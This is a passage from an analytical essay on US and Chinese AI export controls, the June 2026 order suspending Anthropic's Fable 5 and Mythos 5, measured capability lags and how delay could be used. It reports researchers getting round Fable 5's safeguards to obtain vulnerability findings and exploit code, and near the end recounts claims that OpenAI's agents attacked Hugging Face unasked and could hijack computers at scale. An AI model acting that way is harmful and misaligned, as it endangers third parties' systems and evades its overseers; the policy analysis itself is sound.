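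Retraining every weight in a model takes more hardware than running it. The standard method needs about 16 bytes of memory per weight, which for Kimi K3 comes to 45 terabytes, or the memory of 560 H100s. Other methods need less hardware because they leave the original weights unchanged and train a small addition to them. These can be enough to stop a model refusing dangerous requests, so the hardware needed for full retraining is not much of a safeguard. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it attempting cyberattacks in British and American government tests, though it was much less skilled than the best closed models.

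Chip controls can still slow open release by delaying the developers who publish their models, which also delays everyone who relies on those models. This effect disappears if another developer, in America or elsewhere, publishes an equally good model sooner.

A growing number of users rely on Chinese releases. In *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?*, Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) report that Chinese open-weight models handled less than 2% of the traffic on OpenRouter in late 2024 and about 61% of usage among its top models in 2026. OpenRouter lets software developers switch easily between models, so it probably attracts people looking for cheap ones. The figures are weak evidence about companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, but they show how quickly users will switch.

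### Papers, people and the news that something works

Know-how mostly spreads without an exporter who could apply for a licence. American export rules generally exempt published information, and a government that tried to control research papers would face legal and practical difficulties. The US government had a similar problem in the 1990s, when it classed strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the knowledge spread through academic papers and open-source software while industry pressed for change, and the government had largely dismantled the restrictions by 2000.

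Researchers know details that their papers leave out. Graylin and Rosenwasser cite a count by MacroPolo, a research group, which found that more than two thirds of the top AI researchers working in the United States had trained abroad. They add that up to 70% of technical staff at the leading laboratories are foreign-born. A government that tried to keep such people away from sensitive work would also slow its own developers. Woodward and Rogoyski, citing Stanford's AI Index, report that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has already fallen by 89% since 2017, including an 80% fall in 2025 alone. These figures imply a fall of about 45% before 2025, so the decline was much faster in 2025 than in earlier years.

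Even the news that something works is useful to a follower. Suppose 20 ideas look promising, only one works, and each takes one large experiment to test. A developer who tries them in random order needs 10.5 experiments on average. A follower who reads which idea worked needs one. If the leader keeps the method secret but the follower can tell from the announcement that it belongs to a family of five, the follower needs three on average, less than a third as many as the developer.

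Something like this may have happened with reasoning models. In September 2024 OpenAI's o1 showed that training a model to reason at length brought large gains, but the company did not publish its method. Four months later DeepSeek released R1 and described how it had trained the model. DeepSeek may already have been working on the idea, and OpenAI suspects it of distillation, so we can't tell how much the news itself helped.

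When developers have nobody to follow, their ability to search for methods still depends on compute. In the example above, a developer with a fifth of the leader's chips takes five times as long to run its 10.5 experiments. It also has to check that a borrowed method works in its own, larger models, because some gains in small tests disappear at scale.

### The weights rule of January 2025

The AI diffusion rule controlled the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Companies had until January 2026 to comply with some parts of the rule, according to GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress.

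The law firm Faegre Drinker (2025) explains that a new foreign direct product rule extended the control to certain model weights produced abroad. BIS also gave American cloud companies guidance on a less obvious form of export, in which a foreign firm's US subsidiary pays for a training run in an American data centre and then receives the weights.

That guidance dealt with the most plausible way the rule could have delayed a rival. Developers of closed models already have strong commercial reasons not to hand over their weights, and a licence requirement does not stop theft. The rule would mainly have affected American companies that wanted to run their best models in foreign data centres, and foreign developers that trained models in American ones.

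BIS never tested the control, because its head, Jeffrey Kessler, told enforcement officials in May 2025 not to apply it, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*. Enforcing it would probably have made little difference to Chinese developers in that period. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) cites Epoch AI's estimate that the largest Chinese training runs had used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations by October 2026. That is a fifth of the threshold, so the rule would not have covered any released Chinese model, even one trained in an American data centre.

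### How the June 2026 directive took two models offline

The next attempt concerned access to particular models. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which were the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strict limits on cybersecurity requests. Mythos 5 had fewer limits and went only to selected organisations that used it to find and repair software flaws.

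Researchers at Amazon then found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities for them and, in one case, wrote code that showed how to exploit the flaw. After the government learned of their report, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on 12 June. It required a licence before the company could provide either model to any foreign person anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States.

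Anthropic turned both models off for everybody, although the order did not forbid Americans to use them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect at once and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. An internet address can suggest where someone is, but not their nationality.

Access returned in stages:

- On 26 June Lutnick exempted a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, along with Anthropic's own foreign staff, from the requirement for Mythos 5. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the restrictions stayed in place for everyone else.
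- On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models.
- On 1 July Fable 5 became available again worldwide. Anthropic was still working with the government to extend Mythos 5 to more partners, including foreign ones.

In return, Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Anthropic says it will give the government early access to its most capable models, quickly report serious ways around its safeguards, and set aside computing power for government tests. It also trained a new filter, which it says works more than 99% of the time against the technique Amazon found. The filter also blocks more harmless programming requests than before.

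Anthropic maintains that the order was a mistake. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) complained that the letter gave no details of the danger. The company later tested other models and reported that several weaker ones, including Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Every model it tested could also write the one piece of exploit code. If so, a determined foreign user could get everything the order withheld elsewhere. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, and officials may have worried less about the particular flaws than about what the same trick could unlock next.

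Its complaint about the process is easier to support. Kessler told a House committee in July that the order had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one (S&P Global, 2026). If the government had published criteria in advance, Anthropic would have known what to test before the launch.

The order also rested on an uncertain reading of the law. Lutnick relied partly on a power to control emerging technologies and partly on rules against helping military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The law firm Mayer Brown points out that using such grounds to cover every foreigner in the world was unprecedented. BIS had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export if no code or technology was transferred. According to Harvard Law Review, it remains unsettled whether a reply to a foreign user's prompt counts as an export. An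 Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that such an order locks most of a laboratory's engineers out of their own models. This is probably an exaggeration, because their 70% figure counts all foreign-born staff, many of whom may be citizens or permanent residents, whom US export rules do not treat as foreign persons. But suddenly losing even a tenth of its engineers would slow a laboratory, and this order applied to the American developer whose models Washington most wanted to protect.

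### What allies could no longer assume

The first letter made no exception for allies. Businesses and government users in friendly countries lost access without warning, and usually without any right to compensation. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the French president said European governments could not build on models that somebody might switch off overnight.

The loss matters most for cyber defence. If attackers use strong models to find flaws, defenders want equally strong models to find those flaws first. An order that removes a model from an allied bank or power company does not stop attackers who use a different one. Allied governments therefore have to negotiate access to American models, much as they negotiate access to intelligence. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that the G7 countries discussed a "trusted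 partners" scheme for access to the most advanced AI.

Building a national substitute is difficult. The United States and China have about 90% of the computing power used for frontier systems, and Woodward and Rogoyski think only a handful of other states could hope to train a competitive model. They recommend that the rest negotiate guarantees, run models on their own hardware, keep open-weight models as a fallback and share computing capacity with neighbours. They compare the situation to satellite navigation, where Europe built Galileo despite decades of alliance with Washington because the United States could still deny it GPS in a crisis.

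Open-weight models also have a weakness as a fallback, because most of them run on American-designed chips. If the Indonesian or Brazilian government wants to run Kimi K3 in case the United States restricts access to Fable 5, it may need an American licence for the hardware.

Other suppliers saw an opportunity. The day after the order, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 as an open model and advertised access without borders, and the Japanese company Sakana promoted a model as free of export-control risk. Graylin and Rosenwasser present these launches as responses to Washington. The advertising may have been, but frontier models take far longer than a day to train, so the models must have been well under way before the order. CEPA, a Washington think tank, argues that European and Asian customers began to look for less erratic suppliers. That alone doesn't establish whether many of them switched, or how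 much any switching hurt the United States.

### What each kind of control delays

Controls on chips, weights and access act on different people, even when the government has the same rival in mind.

| | Chip control | Licence for closed weights | Order restricting access |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it delays | Training, experiments and large-scale use | Running the model on foreign hardware | Use of one developer's model, and copying from it |
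| Who waits | Developers and companies in the restricted country, and anyone who relies on their models | Foreign data centres and their customers | Foreign users, and home users too if the developer can't separate them |
| When it takes effect | Over a year or more | When the developer next wants to move the weights | The same day |
| After the government lifts it | The rival needs time to buy and install chips | The developer can send the weights at once | Users can return at once |
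| Main way around it | Smuggling, rental and domestic chips | Theft | Another supplier, false accounts or open weights |

The June order lasted 18 days, so it can't have delayed Chinese developers who wanted to train on Fable 5's outputs by much more than that. Halving a rival's compute delays the rival by about four months at the growth rates used earlier. The order's heaviest burden fell on people who were not its main target, because Anthropic already did not offer its models to users in China and the customers it turned away were largely in America and friendly countries.

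A longer order would delay foreign users more, but only until somebody else offered an equally good model without restrictions. Suppose the best open-weight model is eight months behind Fable 5. A foreign company that loses access to Fable 5 waits at most eight months for the same capability, however long the order lasts. If chip controls hold back the developers of open models by another four months, the maximum wait becomes 12 months. Chip controls therefore make the effect of access controls last longer. Access controls can also make chip controls more effective, because they make it harder for a rival to use distillation to make up for missing compute.

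Access orders and chip controls also suit different aims. An access order can protect software companies for a few weeks while they repair flaws that a new model has found. Chip controls are much too slow for that. But an access order is a poor way to hold back a rival's whole industry, because it covers only the models it names, and the rival's developers can keep training their own.

### Later controls, and proposals about Chinese models

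Washington has since relied partly on informal pressure. On 26 June, as the first part of the Anthropic order ended, another American developer said that, at the government's request, it was releasing its next models to a small group of trusted partners first. Graylin and Rosenwasser identify the model as OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Such a request avoids the legal question about exports, but leaves customers with no decision to challenge in court.

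China has proposed a broader system of its own. On 16 October 2026 its commerce and science ministries published a draft that would add 40 technologies to the country's export-control list, 23 of them related to AI. According to ChinaTalk, the draft would require a licence to export the weights and core technology of a model that used at least 10²⁶ operations in training, has at least two trillion parameters, or ranks in the world's top ten on some recognised measure. The Straits Times describes a narrower rule, limited to models trained on data that Beijing considers important to national security or public safety.

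China's draft export controls exempt technology that is already public, so developers have a reason to publish large models before the final rules arrive. They could also design models slightly below the size limit. Only four Chinese models, including Kimi K3, had two trillion parameters or more at the time. Shivam (2026) reports in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* that the public could comment until 15 November and that the new controls would not cover access through websites and other online services.

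If Beijing stopped its developers from publishing their best weights, it would slow the spread of AI in a way that Washington can't, because American law does not prevent Moonshot from publishing a model in China. But Beijing does not seem to be planning this, since the commerce ministry has promised simpler procedures for open-source exports, including automatic licences. The draft looks like an attempt to find out what is leaving the country and to keep the option of stopping it. It would also restrict the sale of Chinese AI companies to foreigners. ChinaTalk links this restriction to Manus, a Chinese start-up that had moved to Singapore. Meta agreed to buy Manus in December 2025, but Beijing had the deal reversed.

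American policymakers have discussed restricting Chinese open-weight models on national security grounds since Kimi K3 appeared. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) reports that, as of mid-October, the US government had neither banned the models nor put their developers on the Entity List over the distillation claims. It had relied on narrower measures, such as bans on government purchases. In November, Singh reported that a source at a leading Chinese laboratory thought Congress might make it illegal to download and use the models in the United States. Nvidia, which sells the chips that American businesses use to run Chinese models, opposes such restrictions.

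An American ban on downloading Chinese models would not delay Chinese developers or users in other countries, who could keep using the same files. It would delay American businesses, mostly small and medium-sized ones, that chose the models because they were cheap. The ban might protect American companies from hidden flaws in the models, and it would send some customers back to American developers.

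## How much delay the controls have bought so far

The fourth premise of the case for delay is that a rival short of chips reaches a given capability later than it otherwise would. Chinese models trail American ones, and several organisations have measured the gap in months. It is harder to say how much of that gap the controls caused, because nobody can observe how China's AI industry would have developed without them.

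### Measured lags

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many tests into a single score for each model. To measure the lag on a given day, Epoch AI takes the best Chinese model so far and finds the last date on which the leading American model was no better, treating scores within one point as equal. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by seven months on average between 2023 and the end of 2025. The lag ranged from four to 14 months and peaked in May 2024, when a Chinese model first overtook GPT-4.

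Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American ones are closed, so the lag between open and closed models is a reasonable stand-in for China's lag in 2026. Epoch AI put it at four months on average from January to late May. That method favors the open models, because it counts one as having caught up unless the closed model is better by a statistically significant margin. If the open model has to score higher outright, the average lag is six months. A cruder estimate is seven months, since open models were 8 points behind on average and the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI.

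Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, for example, was about five months behind the best American models when it came out on 20 April 2026. It scored 151.6, which American models first passed on 18 November 2025, when Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.5. The best American models before Gemini 3 Pro scored about 150.

The US government's AI testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), uses a method from educational testing. It treats models as students and tasks as exam questions, and assumes that

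chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(difficulty − ability)).

CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and found it about as capable as GPT-5, which was eight months older. It estimated the models' abilities by fitting the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks (sets of test tasks). On its scale, a model succeeds half the time on a task whose difficulty equals its ability. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which also runs the export controls, but it says it committed to its set of tests in advance. CAISI (2025) had judged Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking the best Chinese model as of November 2025, though still behind the leading American models.

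The UK AI Security Institute estimated that open models lagged by four to seven months in cybersecurity, compared with six to ten months at the start of 2025, The Decoder reports.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 seemed to upset these estimates in July 2026. Until then, American AI leaders and policymakers had taken comfort in estimates that the US led by six to 12 months, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5, then about five weeks old, in one comparison of front-end coding. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, wrote that K3 had overturned the conventional wisdom of a six- to eight-month lag, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. But K3 beat Fable 5 on only 12 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot itself published, according to a count by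 the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026).

Figures from the autumn conflict on how far Chinese models trail American ones. On 5 October, Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at a record low of 3%, because DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash had scored 81.1 on the LiveBench benchmark and Anthropic's best model 83.4 (The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026)). By late November, the best Chinese model scored 47 on another index and the best American one 65, a gap of 28%, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Newer American models and a recent change in how the second index works explain part of the difference, and neither percentage converts directly into months. Tom's Hardware also cites an Epoch AI estimate of six to seven months between the Chinese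 model GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5. The article suggests that the lag could grow to nine months, but gives no method for that figure.

| Source | Comparison | Period | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models | 2023–2025 | 7 months on average (4 to 14) |
| Epoch AI | Open and closed models | January–May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter rule |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models | April 2026 | 8 months |
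| UK AISI, in The Decoder | Open and closed models, cyber tasks | By July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, in Tom's Hardware | GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5 | Autumn 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

### Why unpublished tests show a longer lag

DeepSeek's own test results put V4 Pro about two months behind the American frontier, not eight. CAISI reproduced one of those results, so the disagreement is mainly about which tests to use. The tasks in two of CAISI's benchmarks are private.

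| Benchmark | Tasks public? | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (OTIS-AIME-2025) | Yes | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond) | Yes | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| Moving programs between languages (PortBench) | No | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set) | No | 46% | 63% | 79% |

V4 Pro matches Opus 4.6 on the two public tests but trails it by 16 or 17 points on the private ones. One likely reason is that developers can tune a model to do well on tests they can see, and Epoch AI thinks the makers of open models plausibly do this more aggressively. Another is that the public tests in the table are too easy to separate the best models, since every score is at least 90%. The private tests also cover different skills, so the difference may not be entirely due to their being private.

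American companies sometimes hold back their best models, which creates a second bias that private tests don't correct. Outsiders can't test a model that a company uses only internally, so they measure the lag from its public release and miss any months before that. On balance, the true lag is probably closer to eight months than four.

### Three months between two simulated attacks

UK AISI has built a simulated company network called The Last Ones, which takes 32 steps to break through and would take a human expert about 20 hours. In March 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported that no public model had completed a similar simulated attack from start to finish, as Woodward and Rogoyski note. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview first completed The Last Ones in April, in three of ten attempts. Kimi K3 completed it in July, in one of ten attempts, according to the *UK AISI /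 CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

The first success by a closed model came about three months before the first by a model that anyone would soon be able to download. Anthropic reported no attempts to distil Mythos Preview, so Moonshot probably did not succeed by copying that model.

The interval is weaker evidence of how skilled the two models are. Two equally good models that made ten attempts each and succeeded four times in total would split those successes at least as unevenly as three to one 58% of the time, so the counts can't show whether K3 in July was as good as Mythos Preview in April. They do show that K3 was behind the best American models of July, which succeeded six and seven times in ten. Equally good models would split at least as unevenly as seven to one only 2% of the time.

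Other results from the same assessment also show K3 behind the best American models. On average, K3 reached step 17 and the best American models reached step 28.5. On 41 tasks that involved exploiting flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, K3 never gained full control of the target, while the best American models did so 20 times on average. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would not get that performance.

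The lag looks longer or shorter depending on which success rate matters. If a model succeeds one time in ten, an attacker who can retry without risk has a better than even chance of success within seven attempts. However, the simulated network has no defenders. In a real network, each failed attempt might alert someone, so a reliable model would be worth much more.

The three-month lag also doesn't show what the controls achieved, because Moonshot might have taken just as long with all the chips it wanted, or it might have reached the same point before Anthropic.

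### Two readings of a short lag

Unless China would otherwise have overtaken the United States, an eight-month lag means the controls have delayed China by at most about eight months. Many commentators treat a lag of months as proof that the controls have failed, but it doesn't show that the delay is zero.

China might have led without the controls, in which case they have delayed it by more than its current lag. Two authors whom supporters of the controls can cite make more limited claims. In *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* (Center for Strategic and International Studies, 2025), Gregory Allen blames DeepSeek's success largely on the flawed first version of the rules. He thinks controls can "at best slow and disrupt Chinese efforts, not stop them". Chris Miller, a historian of the chip industry, argued in AI Frontiers that China would have become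 a far larger chipmaker without the controls on equipment. But he concluded in July 2025 that the controls on chips had not seriously slowed improvements in Chinese models.

The table shows how much the estimated delay depends on the missing comparison. It starts from CAISI's eight-month lag and assumes that methods improve sixfold a year, so each doubling of China's compute is worth about three months.

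| China's compute without controls | Lag without controls | Delay the controls caused |
|---|---|---|
| Same as now | 8 months | None |
| 2 times as much | 5 months | 3 months |
| 4 times as much | 2 months | 6 months |
| 8 times as much | China leads by 1 month | 9 months |

### The year of legal H800s

Nvidia could legally sell the A800 and H800 in China from October 2022 to October 2023, which makes that year the closest thing to a China without chip controls. American officials had expected the first rule to push Chinese buyers back to a chip from 2017, because designing a new one usually takes years. They didn't know that Nvidia could slow the links on finished A100s by blowing electrical fuses built into the chip. Former officials told CSIS that the government understood the problem by December 2022, but it didn't act until the following October.

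Nvidia's sales to China that year exceeded $9 billion, although this includes chips with little use in AI. The Information reported that there was effectively no demand for large-scale smuggling at the time because the legal chips were good enough.

Chinese developers were further behind in 2023 than they are now. GPT-4 appeared in March 2023, and no Chinese model beat it for 14 months. This counts against the idea that China would have led from the start if it had had free access to chips. It is weaker evidence about later years, because many Chinese companies began serious work on such models only after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. With plenty of chips, they might eventually have taken the lead despite starting late.

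In Allen's account, the effect of that year came later, because chips bought in 2023 trained the models of 2024 and 2025. The lag should therefore have shortened first and then widened as the H800s aged. Epoch AI's figures fit the shortening, but the evidence for the widening is mixed. Epoch AI's estimate of the average lag for open models rose from three months (before October 2025) to four (in early 2026), while UK AISI's estimate for cyber tasks fell. Smuggled chips, rented chips and distillation may all have hidden any widening.

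### DeepSeek V3 and R1

DeepSeek's V3 model, released in December 2024, became famous for its low cost. The company said training took 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s, which would cost $5.6 million at $2 per chip-hour. Many people concluded that large numbers of advanced chips were unnecessary.

The headline cost covers only the final training run and leaves out experiments. The consultancy SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek and its parent company, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had about 50,000 chips of the H100's generation and had spent $1.63 billion on servers. The estimate included 10,000 H800s, enough to finish the run in under 12 days, and the other chips were available for experiments. High-Flyer already owned more than 10,000 A100s by mid-2022, before the controls began.

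V3's efficiency was impressive but roughly in line with the trend. Epoch AI estimates that training it took 3.4 × 10²⁴ operations, about a sixth of GPT-4's total. V3 came out 21 months after GPT-4, so the reduction was about 2.8-fold a year, close to the older estimate of algorithmic progress. The reduction for equal performance was larger, because V3 also scored higher than GPT-4.

DeepSeek trained V3 on chips that it could buy legally for a year, so the model does not show what a Chinese laboratory can do under effective chip controls. R1, which followed in January 2025, is a less clear case. Some Chinese media reported that DeepSeek had used banned H100s, which the company would have had good reason to hide. Either way, CSIS considered DeepSeek's models broadly comparable to the best American ones of mid-2024, a lag of roughly half a year.

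The controls may even have helped DeepSeek a little. The 2022 rule left it with chips that have slow links, and several of V3's design features suit such chips. Researchers elsewhere have reproduced some of DeepSeek's results, so any benefit reached American developers too.

### What Chinese executives say about shortages

Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". Wang Qi, an executive at Tencent's cloud business, suggested in 2025 that a lack of advanced chips could slow AI adoption by limiting inference or making it more expensive. But Ren Zhengfei, Huawei's founder, told Xi Jinping in February 2025 that he had become less worried about domestic chip production.

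These statements fit the speakers' commercial interests. Liang buys chips and would gain if the bans ended, while Ren runs a company that supplies the substitutes. Liang's complaint is still useful evidence, because a founder who thought the controls were harmless would have little reason to keep raising them in interviews.

DeepSeek's behaviour supports him. After releasing R1, it restricted access to its paid developer service, presumably because it could not meet demand. Chinese outlets reported idle capacity in 2025, but AI Frontiers suggests that much of it is in badly run data centres owned by state companies, and that many medium-sized data centres are not stable enough to serve models at scale. Measured lags in capability do not capture a shortage of inference capacity.

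A shortage of chips is only one of the handicaps Chinese laboratories face. Qian reports in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that DeepSeek had a twentieth of Anthropic's staff at the end of 2025 and that Chinese laboratories pay about an eighth of American salaries. Of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. Qian says compute shortages make recruitment harder because researchers have less freedom to try new ideas, so the controls may also cause part of the staffing handicap, though the rest would exist without them.

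### Small training runs and a short lag

The size of Chinese training runs is the clearest sign that Chinese developers are short of compute. DeepSeek's V3 used 3.4 × 10²⁴ operations at the end of 2024. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 used an estimated 5.8 × 10²⁴ in January 2026, only 1.7 times as many, at a time when the largest training runs worldwide were growing about fivefold a year. The largest Chinese runs had reached about 2 × 10²⁵ by October 2026, roughly what GPT-4 used in 2023. That puts Chinese developers more than three years behind in the size of their training runs, although they are only months behind in capability.

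The lag formula predicts this kind of contrast. Epoch AI's rather speculative estimate is that training GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations, about 16 times as many as Kimi K2 Thinking. If a follower's compute grows 2.5-fold a year, it needs about three years to close a gap that size, though better methods let it reach the same capability sooner.

| Compute gap used | Methods improve 3x a year | 6x a year | 16x a year |
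|---|---|---|---|
| 7.2-fold (national totals) | 12 months | 9 months | 6 months |
| 16-fold (GPT-5 and Kimi K2 Thinking) | 16 months | 12 months | 9 months |

The measured lag for Kimi K2 Thinking was about seven months. It scored 145 in November 2025, a little below OpenAI's o3 from April. Most of the lags predicted in the table are longer than the measured ones, particularly in the first column.

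Either faster progress in methods or several of the catch-up channels together could account for the whole difference. Adding the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad lowers the prediction based on national totals by one or two months. Distillation probably lowers it more, though the 16-fold rate of improvement already includes some of its effect. Published research also helps Chinese companies catch up.

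Part of the difference may also come from using training runs as the basis for comparison. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max used perhaps 3.6 times as much compute as Kimi K2 Thinking and scored about the same. SemiAnalysis figures that Qian cites suggest post-training will take 55% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute by late 2026, up from 5% in early 2024. A developer with good post-training methods and data can therefore make up for a small pre-training run, although post-training needs chips too.

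If public tests overstate the abilities of Chinese models, the true lag is closer to the prediction, and the other channels account for less of the difference between the predicted and measured lags. The measurements are too rough to show how much each factor contributes.

### From the lag to the delay

To turn the lag into a delay, one needs to know how much compute China would have had with open trade. The Institute for Progress's estimate for sales of Nvidia's B30A offers a starting point. Even in that scenario, the United States would still have added nearly four times as much computing power as China in 2026. If open trade would have left the overall gap at four instead of 7.2, and methods improve sixfold a year, the chip controls have caused a delay of

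ln(7.2 ÷ 4) ÷ ln 15 = 0.22 years,

or a little under three months. This is only a rough guide, because the institute's estimate covers one year of new chips and one fairly advanced model of chip.

It also ignores the controls on equipment. A world without those controls is a more plausible one for China to lead. If SMIC had been able to buy EUV machines from 2019, China might have had several times as much compute by now, which would put it in the lower rows of the counterfactual table above. Miller adds that Western companies would probably have invested less in advanced chipmaking if they had expected SMIC to drive down their profits.

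Estimates that the controls have delayed China by six to 18 months, or by one to three years, need much stronger assumptions. If methods improve at the same rate of sixfold a year, a delay of six to 18 months requires the controls to have cut China's compute by a factor of 4 to 58, and a delay of one to three years requires a factor of 15 to about 3,400. Even if methods improve only threefold a year, a three-year delay requires a 420-fold cut. Any delay much longer than eight months also implies that China would be ahead by now without the controls. On this model, a delay of around six months is conceivable if the equipment controls are included, but three years is not credible.

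### Late models in November 2026

Some Chinese developers have begun to miss their own deadlines. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November 2026 but did not, according to a Reuters report based on unnamed sources (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, The Business Times, 2026). One source blamed the delay partly on better safeguards against distillation and said the new rule on overseas data centres could push the release into 2027.

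Tom's Hardware attributes the delay to a shortage of chips, but that is less likely because the rule was only about a week old and its deadline for existing data centres was still months away. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects limits on distillation to affect updates to existing models first, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). He expects limits on rented chips to have a major impact on the large pre-training runs for flagship models.

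Moonshot is more exposed to the new rule because it prefers to rent chips abroad. It has released a major model every six months since July 2025, which would put Kimi K4 in January 2027. A person familiar with the company told Reuters that losing all its overseas computing could push K4 to mid-2027. At a sixfold rate of improvement, a six-month delay corresponds to losing about three quarters of its compute, which is possible for a company that rents most of what it uses. However, the source was describing the worst case, and Moonshot is already looking for computing power in Europe.

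A delay at Moonshot would not delay China by the same amount, because China's lag depends on whichever Chinese developer is ahead. Paul Triolo, a consultant at DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more than others on foreign data centres, while Z.ai and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei on Chinese chips. If DeepSeek released a model in January that was as good as Moonshot's K4, China's lag might hardly change.

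## What the time gained can be used for

Rough estimates so far suggest that the chip controls have delayed Chinese developers by about three months, or perhaps six with the equipment controls included. The fifth premise of the case for delay is that the benefits of this extra time outweigh its drawbacks. Whether they do depends on how the United States and its allies use the time.

Supporters of the controls have suggested using the time gained to repair defences, make AI systems safer, gain a military or economic advantage, or bargain with Beijing. Washington has never clearly chosen among these goals. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, told the podcast host Robert Wiblin that there had been "very little clarity and very little agreement" on the goal of the controls.

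### Repairing defences before a capability spreads

Toner argued in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) that, because AI capabilities quickly become cheaper to reproduce, trying to keep a dangerous one from every criminal and terrorist indefinitely would take ever more intrusive controls and would still fail. She proposed making better use of what she calls the adaptation buffer, the limited period in which people know what attackers will soon be able to do with AI but most attackers can't do it yet. Its length is roughly

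months of warning before the first capable model + months until the capability is widely available.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) had already recommended this kind of preparation to complement measures that change what AI systems can do.

The clearest example so far is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to selected partners in April 2026 so that they could find and fix flaws in their software. Anthropic reports that Firefox's developers fixed almost 20 times as many security bugs that month as in an average month of 2025. At that rate, they would fix as many bugs in three months as they would have in about five years at the old one. These figures come from the company that sells the model, and a count of bugs doesn't show how serious they were.

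How long this buffer lasted depends on which rival model counts as equivalent to Mythos Preview. Moonshot's Kimi K3 completed the same simulated network attack about three months after Mythos Preview did, though less often. In late 2026, 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* still expected a Chinese model as good as Mythos to be some months away, which would put the lag at well over half a year. Either period is long enough for a browser developer with a strong model to fix a lot of code.

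Other organisations need more time. Firefox can update itself on most users' computers, but a water company may have to shut down equipment before it can install a fix. Toner suggests teaching infrastructure operators about AI-driven attacks, building new defensive software and planning for recovery. For biological threats, she suggests screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment and developing vaccines that work against many pathogens. She offers these as examples and does not estimate how long they would take, but several look likely to take years.

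Chip controls add only modestly to this buffer. Toner calls them useless for stopping someone from putting eight chips in a basement, but a more realistic way to limit who can build the huge clusters that train frontier models. They can therefore delay the first dangerous open-weight model, but they do little once it is available. Better forecasts can add more time. If experts foresee a capability 12 months before the first model has it, and open models follow six months later, the buffer is 18 months. A three-month delay from chip controls would be a sixth of that.

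Toner thought in 2025 that the buffer had already begun for models that could help novices make known pathogens. She also warned that a new technique might suddenly make models already public much more dangerous, which would leave no buffer.

### Slowing down to make AI safer

Developers could also use the time gained for alignment, which means getting AI systems to reliably do what people intend. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made this case in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026). He argued that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and he pointed to OpenAI's agents, which had attacked Hugging Face without being asked to. He feared that within six to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers. He believed that "an extra year or two" of alignment work before models reach critical levels of capability could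 greatly reduce the risk.

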